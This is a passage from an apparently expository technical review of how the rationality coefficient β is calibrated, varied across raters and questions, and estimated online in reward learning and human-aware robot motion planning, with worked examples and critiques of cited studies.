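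They then separated the two uses of β, giving the robot either the true or the default values for choosing questions, and either the true or the default values for interpreting the answers. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The choice of questions mattered a great deal in this simulation. The default values did not identify comparisons as the reliable source, so underestimating β worsened the results in a way that interpreting the answers more cautiously could not fix.

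In another simulation, the true values of β were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. Demonstrations were now the most reliable kind of feedback, and the robot using the default mostly asked for them anyway. Its main error was treating them as more reliable than they were, so the β it used to interpret feedback mattered more.

### The study with seven users

The seven participants were between 21 and 58 years old and worked in the same kind of coloured grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The dot moved six times a second and kept moving in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

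The robot fitted β to each person's feedback on four rewards and then inferred the fifth, repeating this until each reward had been left out once. This gave five trials per person and 35 in total. Calibration reduced regret compared with β = 1 when the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more clearly when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34) because people answered almost perfectly.

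These p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The test treated the 35 trials as independent, but they came from only seven people, with five trials each, and any two trials from the same person shared three of their four calibration rewards. If we counted only whether each person's average result improved, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.016, and that would require all seven to have improved.

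The study makes it plausible that calibration helps when one kind of feedback is hard to give and the default β is too high. It can't establish how much β varies between people, how large the benefit would be with an ordinary joystick, or whether β = 1 was a fair default to compare with. It also tests transfer only from one assigned reward to another, so none of the seven participants was teaching the robot something they wanted for themselves.

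### Whether people can adopt an assigned goal

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a designer can "incept" a reward into someone's head. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to do this on a larger scale, teaching 143 online workers a delivery game in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and pays for fuel at every step. The workers read instructions and drove the van through practice maps before comparing pairs of short routes.

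The researchers then discarded the data of 58 people based on a quiz about the rules. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50, about a third of those who started.

A designer who calibrates β must choose whether to include the other two thirds. Including them gives a low β that partly measures confusion about the rules, which doesn't arise when people act on their own preferences. Excluding them gives a β for unusually attentive people, which is likely to be too high for everyone else. Since overestimating β is usually the more dangerous error, a designer who filters this strictly should lower the result or at least widen the range of β values in the robot's model.

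Even people who know the reward may not use it the way the model assumes. The usual model for comparisons adds up the rewards along each route. Knox and colleagues found that people's answers better matched a model based on how far each route fell short of the best possible driving. Suppose one van saves a little fuel but ends up facing a sheep, while another uses more fuel and ends up next to its destination. Most people would prefer the second. A designer who fits β to summed rewards would count that answer as a mistake and conclude that people are careless.

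The way the designer asks also changes the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the same delivery game. People who were shown each route's summed reward gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model better than the answers of people who saw only the routes. Showing the shortfall from the best driving moved answers towards the model based on that shortfall. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also moved their answers towards the matching model, and changing the wording of the question did so in some settings.

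In the training experiment, the groups judged the same pairs of routes, and the researchers chose the reward scale that best fitted each group's answers, which is equivalent to fitting β. Because the questions were identical, a better fit at the best scale means a higher β. Training therefore raised the β of people whose goal had not changed.

Calibration sessions often give users help they won't have later. In the study with seven users, the screen showed a running score during each demonstration. A robot cannot show a score when the user's goal is unknown, so a β fitted with the score visible will probably be too high for ordinary use.

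### Whether the fitted value carries over

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether training lasts when the task changes. They taught people in the delivery game, then asked them for comparisons in a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Training in summed rewards still had an effect, but training in the shortfall from the best play did not, and people in the shortfall group reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the shortfall is harder to work out and participants also had to learn a second game. Fatigue could also lower β in a long calibration session, and the person might be less tired when they next use the robot.

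How well a fitted β transfers from one reward to another depends on the kind of irrationality. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best β for simulated people under many different rewards, assuming unlimited data. It hardly changed between rewards for short-sighted people, but it varied more for optimists and pessimists, for whom a β fitted to one reward could be wrong for another. With extremely short-sighted people, the fitted β was stable and described their behaviour well, but the robot still could not identify the true reward because so many rewards predicted nearly the same behaviour.

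The stakes may also differ between the calibration task and the new task. Ghosal and colleagues paid by the hour, and Knox and colleagues paid five dollars per session, so participants earned nothing extra for a higher score. A β fitted to points carries over only if one unit of the new reward matters to the person as much as one point did. Someone who is careless with a dot on a grid may be careful when a robot is holding coffee over their laptop. Designers can check this by calibrating on two tasks with different stakes. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, neither is a safe value for a third task.

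Estimating β does not always require an assigned goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that β cannot be identified without a calibration reward, but this is true only if the scale of the rewards is free. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β to ordinary feedback while averaging over the possible rewards, which would work in their own setup. With enough varied comparisons, a robot can learn the product of β and the vector of four colour values. That vector has length 1, so the length of the product is β. Fixing the length changes what β means, because someone who answers carefully but cares little about any of the colours will now get a low β.

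## Letting the coefficient differ between people and between questions

When a robot or assistant learns from many people, its developers usually interpret everyone's answers with the same β. This gives careful people too little weight and careless people too much.

Suppose a careful rater with β = 3 and a careless rater with β = 0.5 both compare A with B. The robot starts with equal odds on the two hypotheses used earlier, that A is better by one unit and that B is better by one unit. The careful rater's answer multiplies the odds that the chosen option is better by about 20, and the careless rater's answer multiplies them by 1.6. If the careful rater picks A and the careless one picks B, a robot that uses the right β for each rater gives a 92 per cent probability that A is better. A robot that assumes the same β for both stays at 50 per cent.

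If two more careless raters also pick B, the probability of A is still 82 per cent, and it would take six careless answers to balance the careful one. With β = 1 for everyone, the probability of A is 12 per cent. Any other positive shared value would also favour B, because most of the raters picked it.

Collecting more answers does not solve the problem. If the two raters answer equally often, 79 per cent of their answers favour an option that is better by one unit, and 86 per cent favour one that is better by two. Under a single β, those percentages imply that the second gap is only 1.4 times the first, when it is actually twice as large. A robot using that ratio would choose a certain gain of one unit over a 60 per cent chance of two units, although the gamble is worth 1.2 units on average. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a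 general proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Boltzmann model can represent such a mixture.

### One coefficient for each teacher

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher, a person who answers the robot's questions, a separate β that the robot knows in advance. Before each question, the robot calculates how accurate its belief would be, on average, after an answer from each possible teacher, and asks the teacher whose answer would make it most accurate. It then updates its belief using that teacher's β.

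A robot can sometimes learn more from a less precise teacher. Suppose the robot already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A teacher with β = 10 will almost certainly pick A either way, so the robot learns almost nothing about the gap. A teacher with β = 1 picks B 38 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 12 per cent of the time if it is 2. If this teacher picks B, the probability of the smaller gap rises from 50 to 76 per cent.

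Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated teachers, whose coefficients ranged from 0 to 4. A robot had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness matter in a restaurant. Over 100 questions, choosing the teacher by expected accuracy worked better than always asking the most precise one, picking one at random, or always asking the one with β = 1. The robot first asked precise teachers, to learn which features were good or bad, and then noisier ones, to learn how much each feature mattered.

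This method requires known coefficients and teachers who all want the same thing, and developers rarely have either. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate the coefficients when the teachers do want the same thing. Every teacher answers the same question many times, and the logarithm of each teacher's odds of picking the better option equals β times the gap between the two options. If one teacher is right 95 per cent of the time and another 62 per cent, the first has about six times the β of the second, whatever the gap is. To find the value of either β, the designer needs a question whose gap is already known.

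In their simulation, the true coefficients were 1 and 0.01. They call their estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061. But they had rescaled the larger estimate to 1, so nearly all the error must be in the smaller one. Its typical error is therefore at least 0.25, which means a teacher who answers at random could look a quarter as precise as the good one.

The units of β are also easy to get wrong. In a case study by Freedman and colleagues, the "teachers" are COVID-19 tests, and the most accurate, a PCR test, has β = 2.54. Having no symptoms is worth 8 and having a fever is worth 0.5, so the gap is 7.5, and this β would mean that the test gets the comparison wrong about once in 190 million times. The coefficients seem to have been calculated as if the gap were 1.

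### Telling imprecision from different tastes

We cannot tell how precise raters are from how often they agree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers who compared summaries agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. That would happen if each were right 84 per cent of the time, if one were always right and the other were right 73 per cent of the time, or if neither made mistakes but they had different preferences in 27 per cent of cases.

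Some methods estimate each rater's reliability together with the values of the options, so a rater who often contradicts the others gets a low reliability. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand emotion, does this for its human annotators, giving each one a separate reliability between 0 and 1 for each aspect of emotion. The prior on these reliabilities averages 0.83 and keeps a few odd answers from lowering an annotator's estimate too much. The researchers warn that the reliabilities are estimates within their model, not independent measures of accuracy.

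Other methods allow a negative coefficient, for raters who tend to report the opposite of what the rewards imply. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of every coefficient and every reward leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well whether it treats most raters as honest or as perverse. A robot that settled on the wrong version would pursue the opposite of what people want. The designer has to rule this out with an outside assumption, for example that a particular rater is reliable.

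Any method that relies on agreement between raters can make someone with unusual tastes look careless. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated coefficients could correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the robot would ask some groups less often. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring instead whether each rater gives the same answer a week later, when the question is reworded, or when the options appear in the opposite order. A rater with rare but firm preferences would score well on this measure, but so would someone who consistently makes the same mistake.

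All these methods require a record of who gave which answer. *PEBS* (2026), which corrects a language model's learned rewards separately for each rater, relies on rater identifiers that stay the same throughout the data. It pulls each rater's correction towards those of the group, which matters because even 20 comparisons leave a wide range of possible coefficients, as the calibration example showed.

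### Precision that depends on the question

A doctor may judge medical questions more precisely than questions about poetry. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore make β depend on both the teacher and the question. They simulated four teachers, each most precise in one region of possible robot behaviour and less precise further away. A learning program queried the teachers for comparisons between clips of a simulated robot.

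When the program put each question to the teacher with the highest β instead of a random one, the average final reward rose from 259 to 890 in a walking task and from 396 to 756 in a balancing task, though the balancing results varied widely between the five runs. Comparisons of clips from different regions were a problem because no teacher was an expert in both. Asking only about similar clips avoided this but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because such questions provide little information. Choosing similar clips on which the program's reward estimates differed raised the score to 794.

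The program could look up every teacher's β for every question, which is impossible with real people. If β is free to change with every question, we also can't estimate its values from choices alone, for the same reason that we can't estimate the separate attention multipliers described earlier.

The designer therefore has to restrict how β varies. One option is to assume each teacher has a single β within each subject. Asking several teachers the same medical question then shows who is most precise about medicine. To find out whether the doctor is more precise about medicine than about poetry, the designer would generally need a known gap in each subject.

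### Demonstrators with different aims

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each demonstrator i a coefficient βᵢ and a deviation εᵢ, the difference between the reward they act on and the true reward. A driver with a low βᵢ wobbles within the lane, while one with a large εᵢ consistently drives too close to the kerb.

The learner starts with a guess at the true reward and at each person's βᵢ and εᵢ, and predicts how each person would behave. It then makes three adjustments and repeats the process:

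- It changes the shared reward to reduce the differences between predicted and actual behaviour, weighting each person's difference by βᵢ.
- It changes each εᵢ to explain what is particular to that person.
- It raises βᵢ if the person earned more than predicted, by the reward they seem to act on, and lowers it if they earned less.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that without these extra parameters, the standard method can do only as well as the average demonstrator. Adding the parameters makes the true reward harder to identify, because the learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain each person entirely by their deviation. The researchers therefore penalise large deviations. Even with this penalty, the learner will mistake an error that all the demonstrators share for part of the reward.

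In small simulated grids, their method earned 30 per cent more on average than the standard one. The gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but had the wrong aim, which suggests that εᵢ contributed more than βᵢ. They also tested it on two Atari games, combining recordings of human players with play by a trained program. Adding the two parameters to the algorithm raised the average score from 755 to 910 in *Space Invaders* and from 8,182 to 9,336 in *Q\*bert*. The human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the program's, so the parameters may have corrected for these differences as well as for the players.

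### What response times add

We could not tell from Ana's choices between tea and coffee whether her value gap was 2 with β = 1 or 1 with β = 2, but we might be able to tell from how long she takes to choose.

The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value between the two options, and the person decides when it reaches one of two boundaries. If we choose the unit of time so that the noise has a standard size, β equals the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person sets them far apart, which makes decisions slower and more accurate. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that if we ignore how long decisions take, this model reduces to the Boltzmann model for two options.

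The two explanations of Ana's choices predict different times:

| Value gap | β | Picks tea | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |

If tea counts as +1 and coffee as −1, her average decision is 0.76 in both rows. Dividing this average by the average time gives 4 in the first row and 1 in the second. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its estimates on this kind of ratio, and notes that experiments often have time stamps even when they weren't designed to study response times.

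Response times identify both β and the gap only if we know how quickly the person turns value into evidence. Otherwise, someone who thinks faster would appear to care more. Many methods avoid estimating β by fixing the boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) allows groups of people with different rewards but places everyone's boundaries at plus and minus one half, which is equivalent to β = 1. If Ana's true gap is 1 and her β is 2, a learner with these boundaries would infer a gap of 0.5 from the ratio, while a learner that used only her choices and assumed β = 1 would infer 2. Response times therefore do not remove the need to model how cautious each person is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) goes further in one respect by giving each rater their own values and hence their own drift.

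The recorded response time includes reading the options and pressing a button as well as deciding. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) estimates this extra time separately. Reading time matters a great deal for language assistants, because one answer may be ten times as long as another and a slow reader could look undecided. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response time as a sign of how strong a preference is, also acknowledges that the relationship is complex.

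### Raters of language assistants

Developers usually keep β = 1 for every rater when they train a reward model, the part of the system that scores a language assistant's answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses β differently, for how strongly training pushes the assistant towards answers with high rewards, which is unrelated to the rater's precision.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) also assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. Half of those are right by luck, so the rater picks the worse option at least 5 per cent of the time, however large the gap. Under the ordinary model, the chance of a wrong answer at a gap of 8 is about 1 in 3,000, so a single misclick can distort the rewards. Lowering β to 0.37 would also allow for 5 per cent errors at that gap, but it would predict 41 per cent errors at a gap of 1, compared with 29 per cent under the constant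 error rate. A constant error rate is therefore better suited to slips unrelated to difficulty.

Discarding answers that people were unsure about is a cruder alternative. The *Survey* reports that removing comparisons that raters felt unsure about generally did not improve the reward model in work on text summarisation. This fits with what Barnett and colleagues found, since hesitant answers carry information about the size of the difference in reward between two options.

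*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for each answer, using a language model as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

turns this into a coefficient between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. This is almost a filter.

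The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information). They paired each correct answer with an answer typical of the bias, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model chose the correct answer.

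| Training | Larger set (about 29,000 cases) | Smaller set (205 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Without this training, the language model was right 42.4 per cent of the time on the larger set. The smaller set had only 21 test questions, and the method's advantage over the untrained model there was not statistically significant. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all failed, as we would expect when three answers in four are wrong.

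A β that depended only on the question also failed, with 9.4 per cent correct on the smaller set, because it reduced the influence of right and wrong answers to the same question equally. The method works because β depends on which answer the rater chose, but this means β no longer describes how people choose. If the correct answer is better by two units, and β is 0.95 for picking it and 0.05 for picking the other, the probabilities of picking each answer are 0.87 and 0.48, which add up to more than one. Here β measures how much the judge trusts the answer, and the judge can overrule the raters.

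The results therefore depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they pointed the wrong way. When they added noise to the scores, the changes in β still helped more than they harmed, but they calculated this from the coefficients without retraining the models.

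These experiments show that a good judge can make training data usable even when most of its answers are wrong. They don't show how much the human answers contribute, which would require a comparison with training on the judge's verdicts alone. The questions also had correct answers. When raters compare two poems or two pieces of advice, a judge may mistake an unusual preference for a bias, and the researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism.

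### Proposals that are hard to judge

An assistant can also affect how well people judge its work. A programmer can check a three-line change to a program in a minute, but may reject a complete rewrite without finding out whether it is better. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this with

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(gain − ρ · g(d)))),

where the gain is how much the proposal would improve things for the user, and d is its distance from the current state. The function g converts distance into difficulty, and ρ sets how much that difficulty puts the user off. κ plays the part of β. Distance does not make the user's answer more random in this model, but makes rejection more likely.

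Suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d², and a proposal at distance 3 has a gain of 3. The difficulty subtracts 4.5 from that gain, so the user accepts only 18 per cent of the time. An assistant that ignored difficulty would infer from repeated rejections that the change is worth −1.5 to the user rather than 3.

The assistant can still learn about ρ from proposals that the user will probably reject. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the gain always equals the distance. Acceptance and rejection are then equally likely at distance 2, but the assistant learns most about ρ from the user's answer at a distance of about 3. It learns little from small proposals, because difficulty hardly affects them, or from very large ones, because the user will reject them whatever ρ is. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, rejection is more likely than acceptance at the most informative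 distance.

Their assistant plans two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it considers both acceptance and rejection by the user, updates its beliefs about the user's goal, ρ and κ in each case, and works out the best next proposal. In a simulated task with large proposals that were hard to judge, it reached the user's goal 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent for an assistant that learned about the user but looked only one step ahead. When proposals were easier to judge, it had no advantage. In a second task, it succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for an assistant that also looked two steps ahead but did not account for what it would learn from the user's first answer.

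The simulated users followed exactly the response model that the assistant assumed, so the experiments test the assistant's planning but not its model of human judgement. The assistant also had the correct measure of distance. For a real change to a program, the designer would have to find out whether reviewers struggle more with the number of changed lines or with how many other parts of the program depend on them.

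## Estimating the coefficient during an interaction and planning around the person

A robot that moves near people needs a β that fits their current behavior, and the right value can change within a minute. Suppose a drone is crossing a room while a woman walks to the door. With a high β, the drone predicts that she will walk in a straight line, so it plans to pass close to that line. If she then steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model, a fixed β keeps the predictions as narrow as before, and the drone may fly into her.

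*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person and has the robot re-estimate it after every step. When the woman steps aside, β falls, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone leaves more room. It can do this without knowing why she stepped aside.

### Updating β after each step

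In their model, the value of a step is minus the total distance the person would walk by taking it and then going straight to the goal. Suppose each step is one metre long, the goal is far away, and the person can go straight towards it, 60 degrees off course, or sideways. The second heading adds about half a metre to the walk and the third about one metre, so we can give the three headings values of 0, −0.5 and −1.

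Suppose also that β is either 0.1 or 5, and that the robot initially assigns each value a probability of 50 per cent. After every step, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

| Heading | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 5 | Belief in β = 0.1 after one such step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.350 | 0.918 | 28% |
| 60 degrees off | 0.333 | 0.075 | 82% |
| Sideways | 0.317 | 0.006 | 98% |

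A sideways step is 51 times as probable at β = 0.1 as at β = 5, so a single one raises the probability of the low value to 98 per cent. A straight step is much weaker evidence for the high value, because someone choosing at random would go straight a third of the time. After one sideways step, the person has to take five straight steps before β = 5 is again more likely.

Slow recovery keeps the robot cautious for longer than necessary, which is usually the safer mistake. But the same arithmetic is dangerous after a long run of straight steps, because the robot would notice a change more slowly the longer it had watched someone walk predictably. Twenty straight steps raise the odds in favour of β = 5 to more than 200 million to one, and the person would then have to take five sideways steps in a row before the low value became more likely.

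Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities between observations, so that old evidence fades. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives an explicit rule:

new probability = (1 − ε) × old probability + ε × initial probability.

Here ε is the assumed chance that β is redrawn from the initial distribution between one step and the next. If ε is 0.1, the robot's estimate recovers from a sideways step after the person takes three straight steps instead of five. However many straight steps came before, one sideways step raises the probability of the low β to at least 81 per cent. If the robot loses sight of the person, its belief about β gradually returns to the initial distribution.

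A real robot considers more than two values of β, but not many more. Fisac and colleagues use about ten, spaced so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before, and Bajcsy uses five. A short list lets the robot finish the update before the person has moved far.

### When the goal is unknown too

The robot can infer the goal and β together by assigning a probability to each combination of the two. Suppose there is a door on the left and one on the right, and the person can walk left, straight ahead or right. If their goal is the left door, these directions have values of 0, −0.5 and −1, and if it is the right door, the order is reversed. The two doors and the same two values of β give four combinations, which start at 25 per cent each.

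If the person walks left, the probability that they are heading for the left door rises to 80 per cent, and the probability that β = 5 rises to 58 per cent. If they walk straight on, each door stays at 50 per cent, but the probability that β = 0.1 rises to 82 per cent, because a careful walker would have turned towards one of the doors. The robot then predicts a wide range of positions, which is sensible if the person is heading for a window between the doors and the model doesn't include that window.

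Estimating β together with the other unknowns becomes slow when there are many of them. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating some of them separately and updating β as if those estimates were correct. Their drone, for example, keeps a running average of the person's walking speed. The robot can also use a fall in β to decide when to repeat a slow estimate.

### From the belief to a flight path

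For each β, the robot predicts where the person will be by spreading probability from their current position over the places they could reach in one step, then from each of those places over the places they could reach in the next step, and so on. It then averages the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its β.

The averaging over β has to come last, because if the model fits a person badly on one step, it will probably fit them badly on the next. If both values of β have a probability of 50 per cent, the probability of two sideways steps in a row is 5.0 per cent. Averaging after each step would give 2.6 per cent, making long detours seem about half as likely as they are.

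The robot uses these maps to check each point on a possible path. Fisac and colleagues count it as a collision when the drone is inside a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any height. Because momentum and wind can carry the drone off its planned path, they use FaSTrack to calculate in advance the furthest it could stray, and they enlarge the square by this margin. The planner adds up the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision and rejects any point where the total exceeds 1 per cent.

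The margin allows for the worst case in the drone's own movement, but the 1 per cent limit is only as reliable as the predictions of the person's movement, which depend partly on ε. Suppose the person has just taken twenty steps straight ahead, and the drone's shortest path crosses the spot the person would reach with a sideways step.

| ε | Predicted chance of a sideways step | The same chance after one sideways step |
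|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 26% |

Without smoothing, the drone would cross the spot even after the person had stepped sideways once. With ε at 0.02, it would cross at first but keep away after the sideways step. With ε at 0.1, it would never cross, however predictably the person walked. At 0.02, the drone would keep away even though β = 5 is still slightly more likely after the sideways step, because a small chance that the model is failing is enough to exceed the limit.

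### The test with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in a room 3.66 metres square, using infrared cameras that measured each person's position about 235 times a second. They then replayed the walks while a simulated drone flew to its own goal. The drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 metres per second, about a quarter of the person's speed, so it had to move out of the way early.

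The researchers compared the robot that kept estimating β with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10, in three situations. In the first, people walked straight to a goal that the robots knew. In the second, they walked to the same goal but had to avoid a coffee spill that the robots did not know about. In the third, they walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robots' list of goals.

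| Situation | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three robots |
| Unseen spill | Largest when the robot estimated β | Shortest when the robot estimated β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three robots | Several seconds shorter when the robot estimated β |

Estimating β therefore did not worsen performance when the model was right. It saved time in both situations where the model was wrong, but increased the distance from the person in only one of them.

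With the spill, the robot with the low fixed β came closer to people than the robot that estimated β. This is surprising, because a robot with little confidence in its predictions should be slow and careful. Very spread-out predictions may be part of the reason. The 30-centimetre square covers only 0.7 per cent of the floor, so if the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, every point would pass the 1 per cent test. The tracking margin enlarges the square and makes this less likely, but a fixed limit can still fail to protect people when the predictions are very uncertain. The low-confidence drone also made large detours, and some of these may have taken it into the path of someone who, in a replay, could not step aside.

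The two baselines are at opposite extremes, and a designer who had to fix β would probably choose a value in between. The test shows that estimating β can be better than being always sure or always unsure. It doesn't show how much a robot would gain over a well-chosen fixed value such as 1, or whether the gain would remain with the less accurate tracking of an ordinary camera. The researchers also flew a small real drone around a person as a demonstration.

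### The risk of the whole path

Fisac and colleagues treat a path's risk as the highest risk at any single moment, which can understate the total risk. Suppose a path has a 0.8 per cent risk of collision at each of five moments. If all five collisions would happen under the same circumstances, for example if the person stopped in the doorway, the total risk is 0.8 per cent. If each would happen after a different detour, the total is 4 per cent. The path passes the 1 per cent test in both cases.

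An exact calculation would have to cover every route the person might take, which is too slow for a robot in flight. Treating the five moments as independent would be quick, but Fisac and colleagues reject this as unrealistic and too cautious, since a person's position at one moment largely determines their position at the next. They acknowledge that their own approximation is optimistic, but argue that the robot keeps replanning and never has to commit to a path that once looked safe, so if the risk rises as the person approaches, it will change course before a collision.

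This reply is reasonable when the robot has time to move. If someone turns and walks straight at the drone, it has to move at least 15 centimetres sideways to leave the square. That takes 0.6 seconds at its planning speed, and the person covers 60 centimetres in that time. The drone must therefore start moving when the person is still about 75 centimetres away, or further once we include the tracking margin. Replanning also does not keep the total risk of a flight below 1 per cent, because each new plan may add risk.

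The researchers' claims became slightly more modest over time. In 2018 they wrote of guaranteeing that the robot's paths would be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability." The abstract of the journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), describes the paths as collision-free only "to a good approximation."

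### Predictions between certainty and the worst case

The journal version also relates the method to reachability analysis, which calculates every state a moving object could reach. For a pedestrian, this gives the forward reachable set, which is every position they could physically reach by a given time. A robot that stays outside this set is safe whatever the person does, provided the calculation uses the right top speed for them. But the set grows very quickly. Someone who starts in the middle of the 3.66-metre room and walks at one metre per second could be anywhere except the corners after two seconds. In one of Bajcsy's examples, the robot has to leave the room to stay outside the set.

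The positions that exceed the 1 per cent limit always lie inside the forward reachable set. They form a narrow band along the expected route when β is high and spread over more of the set as β falls. The robot therefore gives up more space only when the person's behaviour suggests that β is low.

Bajcsy also applies the method to a simulated car. The car drives straight towards one of two known goals, swerves to avoid a pothole missing from the model, or turns away from the only known goal. When it swerves, the predictions widen near the pothole and narrow again once the car is back on course.

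All these predictions assume that people ignore the robot. Fisac and colleagues make the robot responsible for keeping its distance, and argue that a person who also tries to avoid it will only make the flight safer. Bajcsy adds that people's responses to robots are notoriously hard to model, and that a method that detects poor predictions should also handle the resulting errors.

The first argument is not always right. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step aside at the same moment and to the same side. Ignoring people's responses can also make the robot too cautious. If someone stops to let a drone pass, the stop looks irrational under a model that ignores the drone's effect on the person, so the estimate of β falls and the drone keeps further away from someone who was trying to help. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*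 (2021) instead models how people and robots influence each other.

### How long detection takes

Replanning can help only after the robot has detected a change. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time that detection could take. They model how the person's movements raise or lower the robot's belief, and search for the sequence of movements that would bring it to a chosen level soonest.

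In their example, a person in a simulated bookshop walks at 0.6 metres per second or stands still, and the robot expects them to head for the door. β is either 0 or 1, which the robot initially considers equally likely, and the robot records a movement every 0.45 seconds. The shortest time for the probability of β = 0 to reach 90 per cent was between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. In that time, the robot makes two to six observations and a person who keeps walking covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres.

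The time depends on how much room the person has. In the open space near the door, they can walk directly away from it, which is clear evidence that they are not heading there. In a cramped corner between shelves, they may have only two ways to go, and either could be the start of a route to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend that robots be more careful around people in confined spaces.

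Detection also takes longer if the robot starts with high confidence in its model. Raising the probability that β = 0 from 50 to 90 per cent requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. Starting from 10 per cent, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 81, which takes twice as many observations of the same strength.

The researchers warn that a robot cannot react quickly enough if it replans less often than once in this shortest time. Even a robot that replans faster may still be too slow, because the calculation assumes that the person makes the most revealing movements possible. But a robot can react before it is 90 per cent sure that its model has failed. In the earlier example with ε at 0.02, the drone kept away from the person when the probability of the low β was only 46 per cent.

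Observing people more often doesn't necessarily speed up detection. If the robot divides a one-metre sideways step into ten shorter ones, each adds only 10 centimetres to the walk and is only 1.3 times as probable at β = 0.1 as at β = 5. The ten steps multiply the odds by 14, whereas the single long step multiplied them by 51. A designer who changes how often the robot updates its belief therefore has to choose the values of β again, and also ε, since smoothing now happens ten times as often.

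It can take even longer for the robot to regain confidence. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that is 90 per cent sure a person is walking in random directions when they are really walking almost straight. The robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of the truth if the person walks perfectly straight, and 11.2 seconds if they keep veering by 15 degrees, the least typical movement the researchers allowed for a straight walker.

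The longest possible learning time is useful for planning. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver may go straight or turn. The car prepares for both possibilities at first and then commits to one. It has to learn the driver's goal rather than β, but the calculation is the same. When the car started with equal probabilities and committed after 0.33 seconds, the average closest distance between the two cars was −0.76 metres, so they overlapped. When it waited for the longest learning time, the average was 0.55 metres.

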